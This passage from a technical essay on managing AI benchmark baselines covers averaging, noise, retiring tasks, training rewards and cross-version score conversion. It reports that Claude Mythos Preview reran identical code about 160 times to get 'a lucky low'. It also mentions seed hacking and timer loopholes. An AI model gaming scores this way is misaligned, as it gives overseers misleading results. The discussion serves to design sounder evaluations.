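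and the reference times cancel. An arithmetic mean doesn't have this property. Suppose A takes 10 and 40 seconds on two programs and B takes 20 on each. With reference times of 100 and 100 seconds, A's average is 6.25 and B's is 5. With reference times of 50 and 400, A has 7.5 and B has 11.25. The geometric means are equal in both cases.

An AI benchmark that reports geometric mean speedups could replace all its baseline times without changing the ranking of the agents, but only if every agent has a valid time on every task. If the scorer counts a failure as a speedup of 1×, as Accelerate Bench does, the failed task gets the baseline's own time, so a new baseline can change the ranking.

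SPEC also changes the programs, which makes the old and new scores diverge. Its search for new benchmarks brought in 33 programs, of which 24 made it into the suite. Programs kept from the 2017 suite have new inputs or newer source code, so they can behave differently too. SPEC dropped some programs because it couldn't update them and others because they added little information about performance. Heise's *Most important server CPU benchmark gets an update after 9 years* notes that a test based on the 3D-graphics program Blender was removed without a replacement. SPEC gives no formula for converting scores between the suites and found the correlation "far from perfect". It also warns that scores will normally be lower in the new suite because the new reference machine is faster.

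Starting three months after the announcement, anyone submitting a 2017 result to SPEC's website had to include a 2026 result too. After six months, in early November, the site was due to stop accepting 2017 results, though people may still publish them elsewhere if they disclose that the suite has been retired. The overlap produces pairs of results that show how the two suites relate, but on one of SPEC's example machines, full runs of the four old and four new test suites take 169 hours in total, about a week.

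The SPEC members who agree on the programs include AMD, Intel and Nvidia, whose chips the suite measures. The choice of reference machine can't favour any of them, so their influence matters most in the choice of programs and rules. SPEC also limits how much tuning effort can distort the comparison by defining "base" results, which use a relatively simple build process, and "peak" results, which allow more optimisation. An AI benchmark could similarly publish one baseline with ordinary settings and another tuned for a stated number of hours.

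The weakness of scheduled replacement is the wait between releases. A nine-year wait may be tolerable for processors, but the record time in the NanoGPT speedrun once fell by 20% in three months. A yearly schedule would suit AI research tasks better, though each release requires new baselines, checks and reference runs. SOL-ExecBench's designers can replace their baselines whenever a stronger kernel appears. This keeps the baselines current but gives users less notice of what a score will mean.

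### Making the best result the new baseline

In Autoresearch, an agent edits the script, trains for five minutes, and keeps the edit only if the score improves. The improved script then becomes the new baseline, without a committee or a schedule. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. Fortune (2026) reported that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, left the program running overnight and got a 19% performance gain from 37 experiments.

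This rule keeps up with whatever methods the agents discover, but two agents tested a month apart face different targets. It also keeps good luck. If we run identical code 100 times, any ordering of the results is equally likely, so the chance that run $k$ is the best so far is $1/k$. The expected number of new records after the first run is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{100} \approx 4.2$$

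The log would show about four improvements, none of them real. With normally distributed noise, the last record would be about 2.5 standard deviations better than the code's true average.

How much luck matters depends on the machine. *AutoScientists* measured a standard deviation of 0.001 bits per byte across random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) on its H100, so luck over 100 runs would account for a gain of about 0.0025. The system gained 0.0171, about seven times as much. On the Mac mini, *Who Moved the Frontier?* found a standard deviation of 0.038, because the runs were so short. Luck would then account for about 0.095, nearly as much as the real gain from halving the batch size. That estimate comes from 26 runs that varied only the starting parameters, so the true noise may be greater.

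#### A record that nobody could repeat

Claude Mythos Preview acted on this incentive by itself in its 160 or so extra experiments, most of which reran identical code. It named many of them "grind", "finalgrind" and the like, and once planned to "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low." The resulting record was 7.473 microseconds, against a median of about 7.58. Anthropic estimates that gap at roughly two standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.05 microseconds. If the noise is normal, a single run has a 2.3% chance of being that fast, and there is a 97% chance that at least one of 160 runs will be.

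If 7.473 microseconds then becomes the baseline, the code that set the record will almost never match it when run again. If an agent makes that code 1% faster, with a true time of 7.504 microseconds, a single run has only a 28% chance of beating the record, so a real improvement will probably be rejected. The lucky measurement therefore acts as an unintended minimum margin of 1.4%.

Luck can inflate the recorded score, and when the code changes too, it can also let a worse candidate replace a better one. A change that makes the result worse by one standard deviation of noise still appears to be an improvement in about 16% of comparisons with an accurately measured baseline. *Regimes* (2026) describes a self-improvement loop that had this problem because it accepted any gain in accuracy on held-out questions, however small. Starting from an accuracy of 0.88, it accepted five changes in a row.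 The middle ones were real improvements, but the last two were accepted by chance and brought the total gain back down to 0.01.

#### Margins and repeat measurements

The obvious remedy is to require a minimum improvement. The research agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) first runs a fixed baseline with several random seeds to measure the noise. It credits a change only if the gain exceeds a set multiple of that noise, and runs a second seed if the first is inconclusive. One track of the NanoGPT speedrun has a similar rule, which Prime Intellect says is meant to prevent "seed hacking", or trying random seeds until one gives a good result.

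The margin has to grow with the number of attempts. To keep the chance of a false record below 5% over 100 candidates that only match the baseline, each may have only about a 0.05% chance of passing, which requires a margin of 3.3 standard deviations. On the *AutoScientists* H100, this is 0.0033 bits per byte. The seven improvements that the system accepted averaged 0.0024, so a typical one would have missed this margin in a single run. Averaging four runs halves the noise and lowers the margin to about 0.0016. *AutoScientists* confirmed its improvements on several seeds, which it needed to do for only a few of its 75 experiments.

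Under SPEC's even simpler rule, a tester runs the whole suite three times and reports the median for each benchmark, or runs it twice and reports the slower time. For identical code to reach 7.473 microseconds as a median of three, at least two of the three runs must be that fast, and the probability of this is about 0.15%. But the rule doesn't stop an agent from repeating the procedure. With 53 medians, which use about 160 runs, the chance of at least one false record is 8%, which is far below 97% but still a reason to limit submissions.

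The scorer can also use one measurement to choose the winner and fresh ones to set the new baseline. In the Mythos Preview case, the 7.473 measurement would have led to new runs of the same code, and the recorded time would have been close to 7.58. All the runs should stay in the log, because a list of record times alone wouldn't show that the same code was run 160 times. The system in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) records each experiment's prediction and outcome on a card that agents can't alter, partly because loops with a single score are known to game it by changing seeds.

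Stricter rules for renewing a baseline don't necessarily lead to better results. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions. Each loop compared four rewrites at a time, using the same small set of questions throughout, and kept the best rewrite if it beat the current instructions. Hu and Tang then measured the true accuracy on 600 other questions.

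With 16 questions for selection, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the true accuracy. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points. In one follow-up, where loops started from already good instructions and used 16 questions, the reported gains averaged 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while the true changes were −2.2 and 0.

None of the stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tested reliably improved the final result. On the question-classification task, a standard significance test left true accuracy 7.4 and 12.3 points lower for two models, because it also rejected useful changes. The simple rule may have done so well because a lucky score already makes the current version harder to replace. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, though they did not isolate it as the cause.

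Leaving the loop alone and checking its claims separately did work. Scoring the first and the current instructions on 64 unused questions took a tenth of the loop's normal evaluation budget, removed the average bias, and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is still too imprecise to confirm a gain of two or three points. The experiments used instructions and fixed questions rather than training scripts, which a designer can simply run again. But they support letting an agent explore from whatever version currently looks best, while changing an official baseline only after independent measurements.

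A person should also review the winning code, as SOL-ExecBench's designers do, because repeat runs won't expose a loophole. Code that sets a record by moving the work outside the timer will be just as fast on every rerun, and no legitimate submission may ever beat it.

### Retiring the task

A benchmark's maintainers can stop using it when every strong agent passes. Anthropic did this with its research suite once the results could no longer rule anything out. A harder version usually follows, as SWE-bench Pro followed SWE-bench. Nadgir and colleagues call this practice "retire-and-replace" and argue that it throws away useful information.

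The test case was CORE-Bench. Correcting its errors, closing its shortcuts and adding ten tasks produced a revised set of 39 tasks. The best agent still scored 100% and the next four tied at 97.4%, so the repairs did not restore any headroom. However, repeated runs of five agents showed that their stated confidence was unreliable, which the accuracy scores had hidden. The agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32%, and that confidence was no better than guessing at separating their right answers from their wrong ones.

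The program around the model also made a large difference. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in one agent program and 51.3% in another, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%. A company choosing an agent would want to know this, even if it learned nothing new about which model is the most capable.

Another reason to keep a saturated benchmark long enough to inspect it is that its successor may have the same flaws if the same people build it in the same way. Nadgir and colleagues had 30 more tasks, written at the same time as the originals but in mostly different fields. After examining agents' logs, they removed 12 and edited 8, then found problems in five more after further runs. If a designer had swapped in the new tasks without checking them, an agent's failures could have looked like evidence that the science was harder.

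Some of their evidence doesn't depend on keeping the old benchmark. In a small experiment, people reproduced papers more than twice as fast with an agent's help, but the tasks came from 20 other papers. The remaining measurements, such as cost and reliability, don't replace the saturated speed score. An agent that cuts a script's running time to 55 minutes for $5 is more useful than one that does the same for $500, but the comparison doesn't show which agent could reach 20 minutes. If the raw times are available, the designer can uncap the score before retiring the benchmark. If the script can't be made much faster, cost and reliability may be all that's worth measuring.

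An old task can also reveal regressions, even if every agent passes it, provided nobody changes its baseline. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) gives the example of a model that drops 20 points on a familiar test after its developers refresh the training data. The absolute score hardly matters, because the drop is enough to show that something broke.

El Filali and Bedar cite advice from Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, that the best models should initially score between 0.1% and 10% on a replacement. This leaves plenty of room for progress in an evaluation, but a task this hard can be poor for training. With a threshold reward and a 0.1% chance of passing, about 99% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, so the model would learn nothing from them. With a 10% chance, the share would be 43%.

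### Changing the baseline during training

Changing the baseline in an evaluation requires a new version number and, if possible, rescoring the old results. In training, the designer also has to consider how the change will affect the next updates, because the model keeps what it learned from the old rewards.

With GRPO, changing the baseline does not affect the advantages if the reward is a plain speedup or an uncapped normalised score, the recipe divides by each group's standard deviation, and every attempt in a group is scored against the same baseline. Suppose instead that the baseline changes in the middle of a group. Eight attempts all take 50 seconds, but the scorer compares four with the old baseline of 100 seconds and four with the re-measured baseline of 55. Their speedups are 2.0 and 1.1, so the first four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1 for equally fast code. To avoid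 this, the scorer should finish every group under the baseline it started with. If the recipe reuses old attempts, it should also recalculate their rewards from the stored running times.

When a reward is thresholded, tiered or capped, the designer needs to record any switch to a new baseline. In the earlier example, moving the threshold from 100 seconds to 55 restores the learning signal, but the pass rate immediately falls from 100% to 62.5%. Someone who didn't know about the switch would think from the training curve that the model had got worse. The designer should log the training step and both baselines, and score one saved set of attempts under each, so that readers can see how much of the drop comes from the new rule. A plain speedup reward also needs a recorded switch if the recipe doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because the new baseline then changes the size of every update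 on that task.

PPO needs more care because its critic has learned to predict the old rewards. Suppose that, with the reward tiers in *CUDA Agent*, the critic predicts a reward of 3 and a faster baseline lowers the reward for the same kernels to 2. Every attempt, including the best, then has an advantage of about −1 until the critic learns the new rewards. The designer can avoid this by pausing updates to the model while the critic adjusts.

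A restart is necessary when the model has already learned something harmful from the old baseline, such as a loophole that only the old scorer rewarded. Training should then resume from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour appeared. A restart is also necessary when the run is meant to compare two training methods. If one method trained for half its run against an easier baseline, the results can't show which method is better, so both runs should start again under the same rule.

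The best result so far is usually a bad baseline for a threshold reward. If all attempts are equally good and 1,000 have already been made, the chance that any of the next eight sets a record is 8/1,008, or 0.8%. Nearly every group would get identical rewards of zero, and one luckily fast timing could lower that chance further. It is safer to use records only for reporting, hold the training baseline fixed for a long stretch, and raise it at a recorded step once most groups have started to pass.

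The table compares the five policies as ways to run a benchmark.

| Policy | Current meaning | Comparability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze everything | Fades as software and methods improve | High on the same hardware | Low at first, then rises as old systems become hard to maintain |
| Re-run the old code | Follows software and hardware, but not methods | Good side by side, weaker between dates | At least one extra run per comparison |
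| Replace at announced releases | Fresh at release, then fades | High within a release, limited between releases | High, especially if old and new versions overlap |
| Best result so far | Follows the methods that entrants find | Low, because the target keeps moving | Low, plus repeat runs and review of each record |
| Retire the task | Little for ranking, some for cost, reliability and regressions | Old results remain comparable with each other | Low to stop, high to build a successor |

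## Comparing scores across baseline versions

When a designer replaces a baseline, papers and leaderboards still contain scores measured against the old one. Readers can convert some of these scores to the new baseline with simple arithmetic. Others become comparable only if someone reruns the old solutions, and a few can't be made comparable at all.

### Converting by arithmetic

The easiest case is a designer who finds a faster reference solution and times it on the same machine and software as the old one. The agent's running time is still valid, and only the number it was divided by has changed. If the baseline time goes from $B$ to $B'$, an old speedup $s$ becomes

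$$s' = s \times \frac{B'}{B}$$

The logarithm of the speedup shifts by $\log(B'/B)$, which is the same amount for every agent. A normalised score $N$ takes one more step because it has two anchors, the starting solution's result $w$ and the reference value $u$. The raw result is $w + N(u-w)$, and putting it on the scale with the new anchors $w'$ and $u'$ gives

$$N' = \frac{w + N(u-w) - w'}{u'-w'}$$

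This map is linear, so the agents' ranking on the task stays the same as long as the new reference is still better than the new starting solution. The SOL score can also be converted, using a nonlinear formula, if the hardware limit stays the same.

Suppose the reference time for the training script that starts at 100 minutes improves from 60 minutes to 45. The table converts the scores of an agent whose script takes 50 minutes.

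| Score | Old value | New value | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup over reference | 1.2 | 0.9 | multiply by 45/60 |
| log₂ of that speedup | 0.26 | −0.15 | subtract 0.42 |
| Normalised score | 1.25 | 0.91 | multiply by 40/55 |
| Normalised score, capped at 1 | 1 | somewhere from 0.73 to 1 | only a range |
| Threshold at the reference | passed | unknown | none |

The conversion fails in the last two rows because the scorer discarded the 50-minute runtime. A capped score of 1 means only that the script took 60 minutes or less. Scores below the cap convert normally.

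If a threshold reward's cutoff drops from 60 minutes to 45, scripts that failed before still fail, but scripts that passed may not pass again. If 80% of an agent's scripts passed at 60 minutes, anywhere from 0% to 80% could pass at 45. If the cutoff rises instead, only the earlier failures are uncertain.

### Running the old solutions again

The multiplication rule is unreliable if the baseline changed because the software did. Suppose a library upgrade, rather than a better reference, cuts the baseline from 60 minutes to 45. If the agent's script took 50 minutes on the old library, multiplying gives a speedup of 0.9, but this compares a script on the old library with a baseline on the new one. On the new library, the script might take 38 minutes if it calls that library, for a speedup of 1.18, or still take 50 if the agent wrote its own kernels. Someone has to rerun the script to find out,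 as they would after a change to the GPU, data or task.

The designer can re-run either the saved solution or the agent that wrote it. Re-running the saved code shows how good that code is now, but it may underrate the agent, which might have written different code for the new library. Re-running the agent lets it write for the new library, but this costs much more and is possible only while the model is available. When METR (2026) revised its measurements of how long a task AI models can complete, it re-tested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Of the rest, some were no longer publicly available, and others would have needed major changes to the agent program.

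One revision to Anthropic's research suite required new runs. While testing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that limited every model's context (the amount of text it can take into account at once) to 200,000 tokens, even for models that could handle a million. No formula could correct the old scores, because nobody knew what an agent with more context would have done. Anthropic reran Claude Opus 4.6 and put the new scores in its comparison table. The changes did not affect Anthropic's safety conclusions.

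The table doesn't show the old scores next to the new ones, so readers can't see how much the bug mattered. A version number and date beside each figure would have let readers trace it to a particular set of runs. These labels would also help readers trace the two different speedups that Anthropic has published for Opus 4.6 on the training task.

A mistake in the scoring formula is easier to fix. In March 2026, METR (2026) removed a penalty term that had made its fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered its main estimates for recent models by up to 20% and changed its estimates for earlier models less. METR could recalculate the estimates from its records of which tasks each model had passed, without retesting any model.

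### When a new baseline reverses a ranking

Even when every score is converted correctly, the conversion can change which agent has the higher average. Suppose agent P's solutions to two tasks take 2 and 30 seconds, agent Q's take 5 and 10, and the baselines take 20 and 30. A library upgrade then cuts the first baseline to 5 seconds, but the agents' times stay the same because their code doesn't use the library.

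| | P | Q | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedups, old baselines | 10 and 1 | 4 and 3 | |
| Arithmetic mean | 5.5 | 3.5 | P |
| Geometric mean | 3.16 | 3.46 | Q |
| Speedups, new baselines | 2.5 and 1 | 1 and 3 | |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.75 | 2.0 | Q |
| Geometric mean | 1.58 | 1.73 | Q |

P loses the lead on the arithmetic mean although nobody has touched either agent's work. To see why, write the agents' times on task $i$ as $P_i$ and $Q_i$ and the baseline as $B_i$. P has the higher arithmetic mean exactly when

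$$\sum_i B_i\left(\frac{1}{P_i} - \frac{1}{Q_i}\right) > 0$$

The baselines act as weights, so a slower baseline gives its task more influence on the score. In this example, P leads only while the first baseline is above 6.67 seconds. Whenever each agent is faster on at least one task, the designer can put either agent first by setting a slow enough baseline on a task where that agent is faster. If one agent is at least as fast as the other on every task, no choice of baselines can rank it below the other.

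With the geometric mean, the baselines cancel when we divide one agent's score by the other's, as they did for SPEC's reference machine, provided both agents have a valid time on every task. Q's lead over P is

$$\left(\prod_i \frac{P_i}{Q_i}\right)^{1/n} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{5}\times\frac{30}{10}} \approx 1.10$$

under both sets of baselines. This is why Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for normalised results and warned that the arithmetic mean leads to mistaken conclusions.

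No other average of speedups has this property if all tasks count equally. Let $M$ be such an average, and suppose a change of baselines always multiplies every agent's average by the same factor, so that nobody's relative lead changes. If the change multiplies the speedup on task $i$ by $r_i$, then

$$M(r_1s_1,\dots,r_ns_n) = c \cdot M(s_1,\dots,s_n)$$

where $c$ depends only on the $r_i$. An agent with a speedup of 1 on every task has an average of 1, so putting $s_i = 1$ shows that $c = M(r_1,\dots,r_n)$. The average of a product is therefore the product of the averages.

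Now write an agent's speedups in $n$ rotated orders, starting with $s_1$, then $s_2$, and so on. Each list has the same average $M$, because all tasks count equally. Multiplying the lists position by position gives a list in which every entry is $s_1s_2\cdots s_n$. The average of that list is simply $s_1s_2\cdots s_n$, and it must also equal $M^n$. Hence

$$M = (s_1s_2\cdots s_n)^{1/n}$$

which is the geometric mean.

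The geometric mean also makes published averages easier to convert. In the example, the baselines changed by factors of 0.25 and 1, so every geometric mean changes by a factor of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 1}$, or 0.5. An arithmetic mean of 5.5 can't be converted without the results for each task, because it would fall to 1.75 if the speedups were 10 and 1, but only to 5.13 if they were 1 and 10.

### Objections to the geometric mean

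A stable ranking can still be wrong. In *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, Smith (1988) argued that the real measure of a computer is how long it takes to finish a given set of programs. Smith called the geometric mean consistent but "consistently wrong" because it bears no fixed relation to that time.

Smith compares a computer that runs two programs in 1 and 1,000 seconds with one that takes 10 and 100 seconds. Their geometric means are equal, although the second computer's total time is about nine times shorter. Smith also reused a table from Fleming and Wallace in which one program makes up 60% of the work and another 40%. Processor X takes 20 and 40 seconds, Y takes 10 and 80, and Z takes 40 and 20. Y is the slowest by weighted average time (38 seconds, compared with 28 for X and 32 for Z) but the fastest by weighted geometric mean.

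Smith's alternative is to add up the raw times and then normalise the total. P's total is 32 seconds and Q's is 15, so Q is 2.13 times as fast whatever the baseline is. The upgrade lowers the baseline's total from 50 seconds to 35, which reduces both agents' speedups by the same factor. The proof above applies only to averages of separate speedups, so it doesn't rule out this method.

Adding up times also has a weakness for research benchmarks, because the ranking can depend on task lengths, which the designer often sets to suit the computing budget. If the first task ran for ten times as many steps, P would take 20 + 30 = 50 seconds and Q would take 50 + 10 = 60, so P would lead. The ranking by geometric mean would stay the same.

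Another objection to the geometric mean is that it encourages programmers to work on whatever is easiest to improve. A developer of the SunSpider browser speed test made this argument in *Iterating SunSpider*, a 2009 discussion on the webkit-dev mailing list, to defend adding up the times instead. With a geometric mean, doubling the speed of the fastest test raises the score as much as doubling the speed of the slowest. For agent P, halving either time raises the geometric mean speedup by 41%, but halving the 2-second task saves only 3% of the total time, while halving the 30-second task saves 47%.

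These objections are decisive if the tasks represent work that someone has to do, in known proportions. For example, a company that runs the same two training scripts every night should add up their times. Few collections of research tasks are like that. For the rest, the geometric mean is the better choice if the ranking must stay the same when the baseline changes. Publishing the time for each task lets readers calculate either the total or the geometric mean.

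### Linking two versions with shared solutions

If the tasks have changed as well as the baselines, neither kind of average makes old and new scores comparable. This is why SPEC offers no formula for converting results between its 2017 and 2026 suites. The suites differ in their code, data, rules and score calculations, and in which parts of the computer they stress. SPEC considers 2026 results validly comparable only with other 2026 results.

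ServeTheHome's *SPEC Consortium Releases SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suite* compares unofficial results from the same systems on the two suites, mainly to show how the systems' relative positions change.

To keep scores comparable across versions, a designer can run the same solutions or agents on both the old and new versions and divide each new score by the old one. The geometric mean of these ratios is the conversion factor for anything that ran only on the old version. Factors for successive versions can be multiplied, so if the factor is 0.8 from version 1 to version 2 and 0.9 from version 2 to version 3, the factor from version 1 to version 3 is 0.72.

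Linking scores across versions assumes that the revision affects all solutions in roughly the same way. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, recommend checking this with the shared set. If the shifts are about equal and the ranking is stable, the maintainers can present the versions as one linked series. Otherwise they should treat them as separate benchmarks. A link also holds only for the kind of comparison that produced it. For example, a link based on shared runs of complete agents, each with its own program and prompts, can't be used to convert scores that compare models inside one fixed program.

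Errors build up along a chain of conversions. Suppose the ratios for individual solutions vary by about 20% and the designer uses five shared solutions for each link. Each conversion factor is then uncertain by 20%/√5, or about 9%. Independent errors grow with the square root of the number of links, reaching about 18% after four links. A bias in the same direction at every link grows faster, so 5% per link becomes about 22% after four.

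Scores for individual solutions convert less accurately than averages, because each solution also deviates from the typical ratio. Under the same assumptions, a single solution's score converted across four links would typically be off by a factor of about 1.5. If the first version still runs, running the shared set on both it and the latest version replaces the four links with one.

#### A link that failed to be a single factor

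METR's January 2026 revision shows how comparing scores across versions can go wrong. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes humans when the model succeeds at it half the time. The revision expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228, changed 53 of the old ones, and switched evaluation software. The table gives estimates for seven models in both versions.

| Model | Old version | New version | Change |
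|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

All seven models rank the same in both versions, but no single factor converts the old scores to the new ones. The estimates are noisy, and most of the new values lie within the old confidence intervals. Even so, the weaker models' scores fell and the stronger models' scores rose, which makes progress since 2023 appear faster, with the time horizon doubling every 131 days in the new version compared with every 165 days in the old one. Under the standard that Zhu and colleagues propose, the two versions count as separate benchmarks.

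To separate the effect of the software change from that of the new tasks, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. In the new system, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. METR still attributes most of the revision to the new tasks and to random variation.

METR had only old estimates for models from before 2023, and it combined these with the new ones without converting them. The doubling time over the whole period was 196 days, the same as before. This agreement supports the trend less than it seems to, because both calculations use the same estimates for the oldest models. If the estimates for GPT-2 and GPT-3 had dropped as much as those for the GPT-4 models, the combined trend would have been steeper.

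To audit such links, Costa (2026) fitted a line to seven models' time horizons in the new version against those in the old, on logarithmic scales, in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. A constant conversion factor would give a slope of 1. The slope was 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a twofold gap between two models in the old version becomes about a 2.3-fold gap in the new one.

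Seven shared models are too few to establish whether the slope is 1. Costa calculates that a link of this size can reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% departure would take around 31 shared models with similar noise and a similar spread of scores, or fewer if the designer chose them to cover the whole range. A benchmark's strongest agents alone are therefore a poor shared set, because their scores cover only the top of that range.

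The choice of scale also affects the comparison. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with their scores on the harder MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.31 for raw percentages but 0.98 for log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). The gaps between models therefore appear wider on the harder test in percentages, while in log-odds all the scores appear to have shifted by about the same amount.

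### Models that put many benchmarks on one scale

Statistical models extend the idea of a shared set to dozens of benchmarks at once. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which builds on work by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It assumes that the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

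Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The method estimates all of these numbers together from the available scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs.

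Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, with the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. A reader can therefore convert a score on one into an expected score on the other, even for a model that hasn't been tested on both.

The data alone can't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a plan to keep these values as new benchmarks arrive. These two scores then have no uncertainty, and any error in estimating the two models shifts the other models' scores instead. If the fit makes the gap between them 10% too small, stretching it to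 20 points widens every other gap by 11%, and a model that belongs at 170 ends up at about 172.

A model's ECI can change even if nobody has tested the model again, because each new set of results leads to a new fit in which only the anchors stay fixed. An ECI value needs a date for the same reason that a speedup needs a baseline version.

The biggest assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) allows any rising curve for each benchmark, but its main statistical model still ranks all AI models in a single order. If a new version of a benchmark favours different skills, no such curve can correctly convert the scores of specialised models.

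The method also needs benchmarks to have enough models in common. Models from 2020 and 2026 rarely share a benchmark, so their comparison runs through models from the years between, and errors can build up as they do in a chain of ratios. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight even though the questions are the same. Nearly all models score close to zero on the hardest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues suspect that the fit overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

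Anthropic encountered several of these limits when it built its own version of the index, mostly from internal benchmarks. Few models and benchmarks connect its internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic warns that its values are not comparable with the public ECI, even though both use the same formula. It also had few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview, so that model's score has a wide margin of error.

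Speedups can't be entered into the formula directly, because it requires scores between 0% and 100% and a speedup has no maximum. A designer could instead enter the share of research tasks on which an agent reaches 1.5×, but that share also depends on the baseline. Entering shares for several thresholds would count the same tasks several times. The index also rates models, so it can't convert the score of a particular kernel or training script, and the designer still has to run that code.

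### What a result has to record

Most of the failed conversions above are due to discarded information. A speedup of 1.2× can't be converted on its own. It is far more useful if the record also includes the submitted script, its running time (50 minutes), and the baseline's running time (60 minutes) with the same GPU and library versions, along with the baseline's version and the date it was run.

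| What to keep | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Raw result of every run on every task, including failures | Converting to a new baseline, scale or average, and estimating the noise |
| The submitted solution | Running it again after the software, hardware or task changes |
| Hardware, settings and exact library versions, preferably in a container | Recreating the original conditions and separating drift from improvement |
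| The baseline's code, raw results, version and date | Converting old scores and checking which methods were public at the time |
| The scorer's version, time and computing limits, and rules for averaging and failures | Correcting a scoring mistake without new runs |

Zhu and colleagues would add the model, the program around it, and a statement of which parts the designer held fixed. These details matter most for repeating the agent's work, which becomes impossible when a company withdraws the model. The saved solution can outlast the model, so a designer who can store only one large item should keep the solution.
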